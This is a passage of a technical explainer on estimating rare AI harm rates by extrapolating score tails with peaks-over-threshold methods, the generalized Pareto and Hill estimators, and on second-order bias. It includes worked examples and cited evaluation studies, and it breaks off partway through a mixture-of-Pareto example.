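# Estimating rare AI harm rates by peaks-over-threshold extrapolation, and the second-order bias in the estimate

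## Why rare harm rates cannot simply be counted

Peaks-over-threshold extrapolation estimates the probability of events more extreme than any in the data. An analyst takes the observations above a high threshold, fits a curve to them (usually the generalized Pareto distribution) and extends the curve past the largest observation. Researchers have begun to use this method and closely related ones on AI systems, whose worst failures may be too rare to turn up in tests before release. They want to estimate the harm rate, which is the probability that one use of a system, out of a stated population of uses, produces a specified harm. The extended curve has a systematic error, called second-order bias, because the distribution of real data above the threshold approaches the curve's shape only gradually as the threshold rises.

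### What a clean test rules out

A developer tests a system on an evaluation sample of m queries, then deploys it to users, who will send it N queries. The extrapolation ratio R = N/m is often very large. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the daily load of deployed language models at billions. ChatGPT's users alone sent about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. For a test of 1,000 queries and one day of deployment at that volume, R is 2.5 million.

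Suppose the 1,000 tests are independent and none produces a harm. Dividing zero by 1,000 gives an estimate of zero, which nobody should believe. A better question is how high the harm rate could be without making the clean result surprising. If the true rate is p, then m independent tests all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^m. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

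(1 − p)^m = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m.

The 3 is −log 0.05 rounded from 2.996, where log is the natural logarithm. Doctors call the result the rule of three, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits its simple form to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. For m = 1,000 the bound is 0.3%, so the clean test does not rule out a rate that would produce about 3,000 harms in a million uses.

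Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same bound to public safety benchmarks. Zero harms in 520 prompts, the size of the widely cited AdvBench set, leaves an upper bound of 0.57%; zero in 2,100 leaves 0.14%. Kaur also calculated how often a system with a given true harm rate would pass a test without a single failure:

| True harm rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
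|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Counting works well for the failure rate in the top row. A system that fails once in a hundred uses will almost certainly fail at least once in 520 tests, and Kaur argues that critics of safety benchmarks tend to overlook this. For the lower rates further down, a test without a failure is very weak evidence of safety. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses passes a 2,100-query test four times out of five, yet at ChatGPT's 2025 volume it would produce 250,000 harms a day. Ruling out a rate of one in ten million by counting would take about 30 million tests without a failure.

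The bound is a poor estimate of the harm rate. 3,000 harms per million is the highest rate consistent with the clean test at the 95% level, and the true number may be zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that a cautious upper bound can backfire when someone later uses it in a prediction or decision as if it were the expected rate. A similar problem arises in drug safety. Regulators tell companies to use the rule of three for some side effects that surfaced only after a drug went on sale, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can then overstate how often such an effect occurs.

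The calculation also needs a count of independent trials, which published results often lack. Benchmarks often contain many prompts written from one template, and responses to these prompts tend to be similar. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1 among their results, Kaur's correction reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 150 independent ones. If an expert sends a hundred probes and adjusts each one to the last reply, they count as one trial. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which audited what developers publish, found one company counting tasks with 30 attempts each and another allowing between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the challenge's difficulty. When a developer reports "0%" with no denominator or rounding rule, a reader cannot tell whether there were exactly zero failures.

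### The red team as a source of random inputs

NIST's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* defines red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with its developers. Red-teaming is one phase of testing, according to CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, and a system that passes it may still be unsafe.

A red team deliberately searches for failures, so it is unclear at first what population its results could represent. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, makes the question precise by treating the red team as a process D that generates inputs. M(x) is the system's action on input x, and C is a detector that returns 1 when an action is catastrophic. The quantity of interest is the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x is drawn from D. A red team that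 has found no catastrophic action may still have a small chance of finding one on each attempt. That chance is the harm rate for inputs drawn from D, and if it is low enough, billions of samples might contain no failure.

A red team's count of zero harmful outputs is therefore informative, but only about the distribution of inputs it tested. Kaur points out that a clean run on inputs from one distribution places no upper bound on the harm rate under another, because harmful inputs could be almost absent from the test and make up almost all of the deployment. Bounding the deployment rate requires a further assumption about how the two distributions are related. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which lets them study the effect of scale by itself.

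### Graded measurements

A pass-or-fail result discards most of the information a test could provide. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives a harmless example in which a language model's instructions contain a password that it must never reveal. The model picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse the same query nine times and reveal the password on the tenth. A query's elicitation probability is the probability that a randomly sampled response to it shows the target behaviour, which here is revealing the password.

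A tester might run two models on 1,000 queries each, sampling one output per query. For the first model, every elicitation probability is below one in a billion. For the second, ten of the queries have an elicitation probability of 0.005. The second model still has about a 95% chance of finishing the test without a leak (0.995^10 ≈ 0.95), so counting leaks will usually show no difference between the models. Measuring the elicitation probabilities would show that the second model is far closer to failure.

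In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models and used an automated judge to score the replies. With one output per request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 outputs per request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74.0% of them. Some of that rise could come from the judge, because a judge that wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000 would flag about 63% of safe requests at least once over 10,000 outputs. The experiment is still good evidence that a single output is a poor guide to how a model may respond to a query. It also took more than three million outputs per model, so Angell and colleagues went on to develop a way of estimating these probabilities with less computation.

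A risk score is any number given to a query or an output, with higher meaning worse, whose upper tail an evaluator wants to estimate. Elicitation probability is one example. If each deployment query receives one output, the harm rate is the average elicitation probability over all queries. Very different sets of queries can have the same average. A million queries that each have an elicitation probability of 0.00005 will produce about 50 leaks, and so will a million in which 100 queries have a probability of 0.5 and the rest have zero. In the second case, a sample of 1,000 queries has only about a one in ten chance of including a dangerous one, and if it includes none, every score in the sample is zero. Graded scores help when mild cases are informative about severe ones. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that when they aren't, no forecaster who sees only common inputs can predict the rare ones.

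### Three different tails

Writers on "tail risk" in AI fit curves to at least three kinds of data, and a result about one kind does not apply to another.

Each query in the population has an elicitation probability between 0 and 1. Jones and colleagues work with the upper tail of the distribution of these probabilities. To estimate a harm rate, an evaluator has to extend that tail to queries as rare as one in N and then average the probabilities over all queries, including unseen ones.

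**Severity across outputs.** Each observation is one output, scored for severity. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) used a toxicity classifier to score four models' completions of 30,000 prompts, with one completion per prompt from each model. Extrapolating the tail of these scores gives the probability that an output scores above some high level. That probability becomes a harm rate only after someone has shown that outputs above that level do the harm in question.

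Even a simple count can mislead if it counts prompts rather than responses. Kaur describes a disclosure in which Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report counted prompts. Users receive individual responses, and the rate per response can't be calculated from the published figures.

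Data on loss across recorded incidents cover only events that became public and that somebody entered in a repository. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists three repositories that researchers often cite, the AI Incident Database, the OECD AI Incidents Monitor and the AIAAIC repository. Each has its own definition of an incident, and all are subject to reporting bias. Many records give no monetary loss. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses, gives each incident 30 severity ratings on an ordered scale, where a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Severe cases are also scarce. Among the autonomous-vehicle incidents in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), 96% were rated negligible or minor and only three reached "substantial".

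A tail fitted to incidents is furthest from a harm rate, because the data contain no uses in which nothing went wrong. The missing piece shows up when the probability is written as a product:

P(recorded loss above x in one use) = P(recorded incident in one use) × P(loss above x, given a recorded incident).

Incident records alone can inform only the last factor, the size of the loss per incident. Estimating the other, the number of incidents per use, also requires a count of uses from another source, and both estimates omit harms that nobody reported. For this reason, *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, uses past losses to judge how large a loss can get but not to estimate claim rates. The two factors can also move in opposite directions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that incidents per unit of usage appear to be falling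 while the largest losses per incident appear to be rising.

### Some vocabulary, with ten scores

Suppose ten queries have the risk scores 12, 8, 7, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1. The survival probability at a given level is the share of the population above it; in this sample, the share above 6 is three in ten. Conversely, a quantile is the score that a given share of the population exceeds. An order statistic is an observation identified by its rank, so 12 is the largest order statistic here and 7 is the third largest. Tail methods use only the k largest order statistics.

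An evaluator may want the score that one query in 1,000 exceeds. Ten observations are too few to measure this directly, so the evaluator extends a curve beyond them. Suppose the true score is 20 and the evaluator repeats the exercise on five fresh samples. One method gives estimates of 14, 15, 16, 17 and 18. Their average is 16, so the method's bias (the average estimate minus the truth) is −4. Its variance (the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean) is 2. Another method gives 8, 14, 20, 26 and 32, with a bias of zero and a variance of 72. The biased method is better on the usual measure, average squared error, which equals the squared bias plus the variance. Its average squared error is 18, compared with 72 for the unbiased method. In practice, the evaluator has only one sample. Resampling from it gives some idea of the variance, but the resulting estimates can be close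 together and still far from the truth.

### Which way, and by how much

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a plain-language account of the work by Jones and colleagues, compares extrapolation to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison also shows how the method can fail. In summer, many lakes have a layer some metres below the surface where the temperature drops abruptly, and a straight line through the shallow readings would miss that drop.

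Tail methods use the logarithm of rarity to measure how far into the tail a query lies. On this scale, a one-in-1,000 query lies at log 1,000, or 6.9, and a one-in-2.5-billion query lies at 21.6. An evaluator who tests 1,000 queries and forecasts a day of ChatGPT traffic therefore extends the curve beyond the data by more than twice the distance the data cover. Over that distance, a bend too slight to see in the sample can grow into a large error. The direction of the error matters as well as its size, because the consequences differ. A forecast that is too high may delay a safe release, while one that is too low, as Jones and colleagues note, gives developers a false sense of security.

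The forecast can also be wrong for reasons other than bending. Schwarzer and Niekum imagine a chat model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in a hundred million. If users send ten billion prompts after release, about a hundred will be of this sort, but a developer who tests only a million will most likely see none. If those prompts form a separate kind, the forecast would be far too low even if the curve through the test scores were perfectly straight.

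## The peaks-over-threshold method

To forecast scores rarer than any in the sample, an evaluator needs a reason to prefer one continuation of the curve over another. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and other rare values, gives a reason. For most familiar distributions, the scores above a high threshold u approximately follow one family of curves, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. The peaks-over-threshold method can therefore use only the top k scores.

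### The limit theorem

De Haan (1971) introduced an early version of the result in *Weak Limits of Residual Life Times* with the example of the remaining life of a light bulb that has already burned for t hours. If bulb lifetimes are exponentially distributed, the remaining life has the same distribution at every age, but for other lifetimes it changes with t. De Haan supposed that lifetimes have no upper limit and that, apart from a change of scale, the distribution of remaining life approaches a fixed shape as t grows. He proved that this shape must be either exponential or Pareto, whose tail falls off as a power. The same reasoning applies to a risk score that has already passed u.

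The core of the proof is to raise the threshold twice. Let S(y) be the limiting probability that an exceedance is larger than y, in units that make the scale 1. Suppose a score passes y and then goes a further x, measured in the units that suit the higher threshold. It has then passed y + xA(y), where A(y) is the size of the new unit. If the shape is the same at both thresholds,

S(y + xA(y)) = S(y)S(x).

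The right-hand side is symmetric in x and y, so the left-hand side must be too, which means A(y) = 1 + ξy for some constant ξ. If ξ = 0, the only solution is an exponential distribution, and if ξ > 0, the only solution is a Pareto tail. A negative ξ requires the score to have a finite upper limit, a case de Haan's paper did not cover.

The full Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem covers all three cases. Its condition concerns the largest of n independent draws of the score X. After subtracting a constant b_n and dividing by a positive constant a_n, the distribution of this maximum must approach some limit, other than a single point, as n grows. The theorem states that this happens exactly when there is a positive scale σ_u for which, as u rises towards the upper end of the distribution,

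P(X − u > σ_u y | X > u) → (1 + ξy)^(−1/ξ),

with e^(−y) on the right when ξ = 0. Smith and Weissman, in *Extreme Values*, credit the general proof to Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, and the proof for ξ ≥ 0 to De Haan and Balkema (1974), in *Residual life time at great age*.

According to Pickands, the condition holds for "all common continuous distribution functions". It can fail for scores that take only whole-number values. Suppose that, for every n, half of the outputs scoring at least n also score at least n + 1. Then, however high the threshold, the scores above it still fall a full point apart, with half the cases at the lowest one, so their distribution never approaches a continuous curve. The theorem also does not establish how high u must be to keep second-order bias small.

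### The three shapes

In practice an analyst treats the limit as if it held exactly above some finite threshold. The exceedances then follow the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD), which has a scale σ and a shape ξ:

P(X > u + y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), or e^(−y/σ) when ξ = 0.

When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. Far above u, doubling the distance from u divides the survival probability by about 2^(1/ξ), which is 16 for ξ = 0.25. *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold* (Padoan and Rizzelli, 2025) estimated ξ at about 0.35 for daily losses on the Dow Jones index between 1985 and 2019. In heavy-tailed data, a few observations can dominate the total. Smith and Weissman describe 393 insurance claims by an oil company, where the largest claim made up 26% of the total cost and the top ten made up 55%. If ξ is 1 or more, the mean is infinite.

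When ξ is zero, the tail is exponential, and each increase of σ in the score divides the survival probability by e, or about 2.7. When ξ is negative, the tail ends at u + σ/|ξ|, and any higher score has zero probability under the GPD. Padoan and Rizzelli's main estimate for summer temperatures in Milan was ξ = −0.34, which puts the highest possible temperature at 38.8°C.

### From scores to a probability

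An evaluator with m scores chooses a value of k and usually sets u equal to the (k + 1)th largest score, so that k scores lie above it. Subtracting u from each of those gives the exceedances y_1, …, y_k. The usual way to fit the GPD is maximum likelihood, which picks the σ and ξ that would make the observed exceedances most probable. This means minimising

k log σ + (1 + 1/ξ) Σ log(1 + ξy_i/σ).

Smith and Weissman describe a shortcut that requires a computer to search only over the ratio τ = ξ/σ. For any fixed τ, the best ξ is the average of log(1 + τy_i).

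The fitted curve gives the probability of passing x for a score that has already passed u. Multiplying by the share of scores above u turns this into a probability for the whole population:

P(X > x) ≈ (k/m)(1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Solving for x gives quantiles. The score that one query in N exceeds is

x_N ≈ u + (σ/ξ)((kR)^ξ − 1), or u + σ log(kR) when ξ = 0,

where R = N/m is the extrapolation ratio. For m = 10,000, k = 500 and a deployment of 100 million queries, kR is 5 million. With σ = 1, the one-in-100-million score is u + 15.4 if ξ is 0 and u + 36.8 if ξ is 0.1.

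The calculation assumes that exceedances are independent. River levels violate this assumption because one flood can keep the water above u for days. *Second-Order Refined Peaks-Over-Threshold Modelling for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Beirlant, Joossens and Segers, 2009) describes the standard remedy of grouping the high readings into clusters and fitting the GPD to the peak of each cluster. Prompts written from one template can form clusters in the same way.

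### A simpler estimate for heavy tails

If the evaluator is willing to assume that ξ is positive, a method with one parameter is available. For a heavy tail, the ratio X/u of a high score to the threshold approximately follows a Pareto distribution:

P(X/u > r | X > u) ≈ r^(−1/ξ).

The logarithm of the ratio then has an exponential distribution with mean ξ. The Hill estimator is therefore the average log ratio,

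ξ_Hill = (1/k) Σ log(X_i/u),

where the sum runs over the top k scores. Putting this estimate into the Pareto formula gives the Weissman tail estimator:

P(X > x) ≈ (k/m)(x/u)^(−1/ξ).

The ten scores used earlier (12, 8, 7, 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1) are far too few for a real analysis, but they show the arithmetic. With k = 3, the threshold is 5. The log ratios are log(12/5) = 0.88, log(8/5) = 0.47 and log(7/5) = 0.34, so the Hill estimate is 0.56. The Weissman formula gives a one-in-1,000 score of 5 × 300^0.56, or about 122. With k = 2, the threshold is 7, the Hill estimate falls to 0.34 and the one-in-1,000 score to about 42.

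Scarrott and MacDonald (2012) note in *A Review of Extreme Value Threshold Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification* that the Hill estimator also depends on where the scale has its zero. Adding 10 to each of the ten scores doesn't change which queries are dangerous, but with k = 3 it lowers the Hill estimate from 0.56 to 0.23. The GPD fit uses differences from u, so the same change does not affect it. This is a good reason to prefer the GPD when a risk score has an arbitrary zero.

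In exchange, the Hill estimator is much less variable. Beirlant and colleagues give the variances of the two estimates of ξ in large samples:

- GPD fit by maximum likelihood: (1 + ξ)²/k, for ξ above −1/2
- Hill estimator: ξ²/k, for ξ above 0

For a tail with ξ = 0.25, the GPD estimate of ξ has 25 times the variance of the Hill estimate, so it needs 25 times as many exceedances to reach the same precision. The Hill estimate has lower variance because it assumes a Pareto tail, which fixes σ at ξu and leaves only ξ to estimate. Neither variance includes second-order bias.

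### How much the shape matters

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 test queries score above u, that σ = 1, and that scores above u + 12 correspond to a harm. If the exceedances are exponential, the largest of the 500 will typically lie around u + 6 or u + 7, so the target is nearly twice as far above the threshold as any observation. The estimated rate depends heavily on ξ:

| Shape ξ | Calculation | Estimated rate above u + 12 | Expected cases in 10 million uses |
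|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | the tail ends at u + 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.05 × e^(−12) | 3 in 10 million | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 × 2.2^(−10) | 1.9 in 100,000 | 190 |

With 500 exceedances and ξ near zero, the standard error of ξ is 1/√500, or about 0.045, so the outer rows of the table are a little over two standard errors from the middle one. The estimated rate is 3.4 in a million one standard error above zero (ξ = 0.045) and 1.6 in a billion one standard error below it (ξ = −0.045), about 2,000 times lower.

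Errors in σ partly offset the effect of errors in ξ, because the two estimates are negatively correlated. A sample that makes ξ too high tends to make σ too low. If the true values are ξ = 0 and σ = 1, a sample that gives ξ = 0.1 will typically give σ of about 0.9. The estimated rate is then 1.0 in 100,000 instead of 1.9, which is still more than 30 times the true rate. A sample that gives ξ = −0.1 will typically give σ of about 1.1. The tail then ends at u + 11, and the estimated rate is still zero.

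Almost all the uncertainty comes from the shape parameter ξ. The share of scores above u adds little, since it is 5% with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. The uncertainty in ξ shrinks slowly as the sample grows. Reducing its standard error to 0.01 would take 10,000 exceedances, and comparing the tails of two language models with that precision would take more.

### Choosing the threshold

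A low threshold keeps more exceedances and so reduces the variance, but it also extends the fit into a part of the distribution where the GPD may be a poor approximation. Beirlant, Maribe and colleagues (2018), in *Bias Reduced Peaks over Threshold Tail Estimation*, call choosing the threshold the main difficulty in applying the theory, and note that most automatic procedures are for heavy tails only. Some analysts use a fixed rule. For m = 10,000, taking the top 10% gives k = 1,000, while taking the square root of the sample size gives k = 100. Scarrott and MacDonald point out that fixed-percentage rules are common but theoretically inappropriate, because the share of data above the threshold should shrink as the sample grows.

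The usual alternative is a threshold-stability plot, which relies on a property of the GPD. If exceedances over u follow a GPD with scale σ and shape ξ, exceedances over any higher threshold v follow one with the same ξ and scale σ + ξ(v − u). The analyst fits the GPD at many thresholds and plots the estimates of ξ against them, with confidence intervals. Once the threshold is high enough for the GPD to hold, the estimates should level off, apart from sampling noise. The analyst picks the lowest threshold in the level range because it keeps the most data. A related plot shows the average exceedance over each threshold, which should follow a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ) where the GPD holds.

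These plots can support more than one threshold. Scarrott and MacDonald applied them to daily rainfall in Fort Collins, Colorado, a standard teaching dataset. Earlier authors had suggested a threshold of 0.395 inches, which leaves more than 1,000 exceedances and gives ξ = 0.21 with a standard error of 0.04. The plot of average exceedances becomes nearly straight there, but it also becomes straight above 1.2 inches, where 138 exceedances remain and ξ is 0.003 with a standard error of 0.09. The first fit implies a heavy tail and the second an almost exactly exponential one. A plot of Hill estimates suggests a third threshold, 0.85 inches. An analyst who picks one of the three and reports only the standard error of that fit leaves out the uncertainty about the threshold, which may be larger.

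A level stretch is also weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring points on the plot share most of their data. The exceedances over a high threshold are a subset of those over a lower one, so a chance feature among the top scores can shift many estimates in the same direction and make their agreement look like independent evidence.

### Why a good fit is not enough

A curve that fits the data above u very well may still be wrong further out. The next table compares three curves for 500 exceedances. The outer two have shapes about one standard error from zero, and their scales differ from 1 as sampling error would typically make them. Every row except the last shows how many exceedances each curve predicts above a given level.

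| Level | ξ = −0.05, σ = 1.05 | ξ = 0, σ = 1 | ξ = 0.05, σ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u + 1 | 188 | 184 | 179 |
| u + 2 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| u + 3 | 23 | 25 | 27 |
| u + 4 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| u + 6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Rate above u + 12, per million uses | 0.002 | 0.3 | 2.8 |

Chance alone would move the count above u + 3 by about five in either direction, which is more than the difference between the curves. A goodness-of-fit test would usually accept the middle curve even if one of the outer curves were correct, because goodness of fit depends almost entirely on the region where scores are plentiful, and the three curves nearly coincide there. Yet their rates at u + 12 differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

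Smith and Weissman fitted the counterpart of the GPD for annual maxima to the highest temperature of each year from 1984 to 2020 in Kelowna, British Columbia. The estimated shape parameter was −0.42 with a standard error of 0.10, which was strong statistical evidence that temperatures there had an upper limit. The estimated limit was 39.8°C, but the temperature reached 44.6°C on June 30, 2021.

Smith and Weissman then relate the Kelowna maxima to regional and global warming, which the first fit did not include. Warming may explain part of the error, although 37 maxima are also a small sample for estimating an endpoint. In either case, the significance test on ξ did not reveal the problem, because it assumes that all the data came from one unchanging distribution of the chosen form. An evaluator relies on the same assumption when they test one version of a model and deploy another, or when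 users change their behaviour after release.

### Predicting the next exceedance

The estimates so far use a single fitted σ and ξ in the tail formula. Padoan and Rizzelli predict the next observation above a high threshold, which may be higher than any value in the data. They predict a full distribution for that observation and derive from it an interval meant to contain the next exceedance 95% of the time. The interval accounts for the randomness of the future observation, which an estimate of a fixed quantile does not account for. One version of their method uses fitted parameters, and a Bayesian version averages the GPD over all plausible values of σ and ξ, weighted by how well each pair agrees with the data and with a prior distribution.

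Averaging over the sampling errors of σ and ξ raises the estimated rate most when the target is far beyond the data, because high values of ξ raise the rate by much more than low values can reduce it. In the example with a target of u + 12 and a best fit of ξ = 0, averaging gives a rate of roughly 13 in 10 million, about four times the 3 in 10 million from the best fit alone.

Padoan and Rizzelli's analysis of Milan shows the same effect. They used 3,140 daily maximum temperatures from the summers of 1991 to 2023, of which 169 exceeded 34°C, and treated the days as independent although hot days tend to cluster. For the next temperature above 34°C, the methods almost agree. Maximum likelihood gives a 95% interval of 34.1 to 37.5°C, and the Bayesian method gives 34.1 to 37.6°C. At the most extreme threshold they tried, around 37.6°C, the maximum-likelihood interval runs from 37.6 to 38.4°C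 and the Bayesian one from 37.4 to 41.6°C. The Bayesian interval is about five times as wide and seems more realistic, since 169 exceedances cannot determine the end of the tail to within a degree. Both methods' intervals for August 12, 2024 included the 36°C that Milan recorded that day, but this does little to decide between them because 36°C is well within the range of the earlier data.

Padoan and Rizzelli also prove that, as the sample grows, their intervals come to contain future exceedances at the stated rate. The proof limits how far a forecast can extrapolate. Let r be the share of the data above u divided by the target probability. For the estimated probability of a single rare event to be accurate, log r must become small relative to √k when ξ is positive, and (log r)² must become small relative to √k when ξ is zero. When ξ is negative, the condition is stricter, with a power of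 r in place of the logarithm. In the example with ξ = 0, log r is 12, so (log r)² is 144, while √k is about 22. The theorem describes growing samples and sets no cutoff for a single one, but 144 is much larger than 22, so the guarantee gives this forecast little support. A larger k would improve the ratio, but with the same 10,000 queries it would also lower the threshold to where the GPD fits less well.

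## What second-order bias is and which way it pushes

The error from lowering the threshold depends on how quickly the tail approaches its limiting shape. For heavy tails, statisticians usually describe this convergence by adding a second term to the Pareto formula.

### A tail with a second term

Suppose that for large x

P(X > x) = C x^(−1/ξ) (1 + D x^τ), with τ < 0.

The factor outside the brackets is a pure Pareto tail. The term D x^τ is the relative departure from it, which shrinks like a power of x. Moderately high scores are more common than the pure Pareto tail implies if D is positive, and less common if D is negative.

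For forecasting, it is more convenient to describe the departure in terms of rarity. The tail-quantile curve q(y) gives the score that a fraction e^(−y) of the population exceeds, so q(log t) is the one-in-t score. Inverting the formula above gives

q(log t) = C^ξ t^ξ (1 + a(t)), where a(t) ≈ ξ D C^ρ t^ρ and ρ = ξτ.

The second-order parameter ρ determines how fast the relative departure a(t) shrinks as scores become rarer. When scores become ten times rarer, the departure shrinks by a factor of 10 if ρ = −1, about 3.2 if ρ = −0.5, and only 1.26 if ρ = −0.1. With ρ = −0.1, scores must become ten billion times rarer for the departure to shrink tenfold.

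The general definition allows for extra factors that change more slowly than any power, such as logarithms. It requires a(t) to keep the same sign once t is large and a(ts)/a(t) to approach s^ρ for every positive s. Mathematicians call this second-order regular variation. Beirlant and colleagues list the values for four common heavy-tailed families:

| Family | Survival probability | ξ | τ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
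| Burr | (1 + x^(−ρ/ξ)/β)^(1/ρ) | any positive value | ρ/ξ | any negative value |
| Fréchet | 1 − exp(−x^(−α)) | 1/α | −α | −1 |
| Student t, ν degrees of freedom | no simple formula | 1/ν | −2 | −2/ν |
| GPD with positive ξ | (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ) | ξ | −1 | −ξ |

The table measures departures from a pure Pareto tail, which the Hill estimator assumes. It includes the GPD, even though the GPD is the limit in the peaks-over-threshold theorem, because a GPD approaches a pure Pareto form only far out in the tail. A Hill estimate therefore has second-order bias even when the data follow a GPD exactly.

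### Another error with the same name

In much of statistics, "second-order bias" instead means the average error of order 1/n that maximum likelihood estimates from n observations usually have, even when the model is exactly right. *Improved estimation in a general multivariate elliptical model* (2015) and *Bias-Corrected Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Parameters of the Generalized Pareto Distribution* (Giles, Feng and Godwin, 2011) both use the term this way. Giles and colleagues simulated data that followed a GPD exactly, with ξ = 0.2. Their average estimate of ξ was too low by 26% with 50 observations, 13% with 100, 6% with 200 and 2.5% with 500.

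Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, found that in small samples the GPD's scale estimate is biased upwards and its shape estimate downwards. These biases partly offset each other, but forecasts far into the tail still tend to understate extreme events.

More data affects the two biases differently. If an evaluator collects ten times as many queries and again fits the top 10%, the small-sample bias falls about tenfold, because there are ten times as many exceedances. The second-order bias of extreme value theory stays the same, because the threshold is no higher. If the evaluator instead lowers the threshold to get more exceedances, the small-sample bias shrinks but the second-order bias usually grows.

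### How the bias enters the Hill estimate

With m scores and the top k above the threshold, the threshold is roughly the one-in-t score, where t = m/k. Each score above it is rarer than the threshold by some random factor Y, which is at least 1 and exceeds s with probability 1/s. Taking logarithms of the quantile formula, the log ratio of such a score to the threshold is about

log(X/u) ≈ ξ log Y + a(tY) − a(t) ≈ ξ log Y + a(t)(Y^ρ − 1).

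The Hill estimator averages these log ratios. The average of log Y is 1 and the average of Y^ρ is 1/(1 − ρ), so the Hill estimate is centred on

ξ + a(m/k) × ρ/(1 − ρ).

Beirlant and colleagues state the result in terms of λ, the limit of √k a(m/k) as the sample grows. The bias is λρ/(1 − ρ) divided by √k, and the standard error is ξ divided by √k, so λ measures how large the bias is relative to the noise. If λ is zero, the bias becomes negligible compared with the standard error; otherwise it remains a fixed number of standard errors however large the sample.

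Since ρ is negative, the formula implies that a positive second term makes the Hill estimate too low, which makes the forecast harm rate too low. A negative second term makes both too high. All four families in the table have a negative second term, so the Hill estimator tends to overstate how heavy their tails are. Someone who tested the method only on these textbook distributions could easily conclude that it generally overestimates harm rates.

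Sources define λ differently. *On Asymptotic Properties of the Separating Hill Estimator* (2015) gives the Hill bias as λ/(1 − ρ), without the ρ in the numerator. Its λ comes from a function A that equals ρa, so it has the opposite sign to the λ used here. *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart, 2026) also uses A, and shows that when A is negative and large compared with 1/√k, the Hill estimator will almost certainly make the tail look too light.

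### The GPD can err the other way

For the GPD fitted by maximum likelihood, the corresponding bias in ξ is λb divided by √k, where

b = ρ(1 + ξ)(ξ + ρ) / [ξ(1 − ρ)(1 + ξ − ρ)].

The factor (ξ + ρ) can be positive or negative. The next table uses ξ = 0.5 and a departure of a(m/k) = 0.1, so the score at the threshold is 10% higher than it would be under the pure Pareto tail.

| ρ | Bias of the Hill estimate | Bias of the GPD estimate |
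|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | −0.020 | −0.009 |
| −0.5 | −0.033 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.050 | +0.030 |
| −2 | −0.067 | +0.086 |

When ρ lies between −ξ and 0, the same departure biases the Hill and GPD estimates in the same direction. When ρ is below −ξ, it biases them in opposite directions, so a Hill estimate can understate a system's harm rate while a GPD fit to the same scores overstates it. Disagreement between the two estimates is some evidence of second-order bias, but agreement does not rule it out, because slow departures (ρ between −ξ and 0) move both the same way.

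The zero occurs at ρ = −ξ because the GPD already includes a departure from the Pareto tail that fades at the corresponding rate, τ = −1. On a plot of log survival against log score, a Pareto tail is a straight line and a GPD is a curve that straightens at that rate. If the real departure fades faster, the GPD keeps bending too far into the tail.

Adding a positive constant to every score creates this kind of departure, with a positive second term and τ = −1. That is why adding 10 to the ten example scores lowered their Hill estimate.

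### A forecast of one in a million

Beirlant and colleagues use a mixture of two Pareto tails as a hard case for both estimators:

P(X > x) = (1/3) x^(−2) (1 + 2x^(−2)), for x of at least 1.

It can be pictured as a mixture in which a third of the queries come from a source with survival x^(−2) and the other two-thirds from one with the lighter tail x^(−4). Heavy-source queries make up 70% of the top tenth of scores and 95% of the top hundredth. Their share approaches 100% at still higher scores, so the true shape is ξ = 0.5. The second term has τ = −2, which gives ρ = −1 and a(t) ≈ 3/t.

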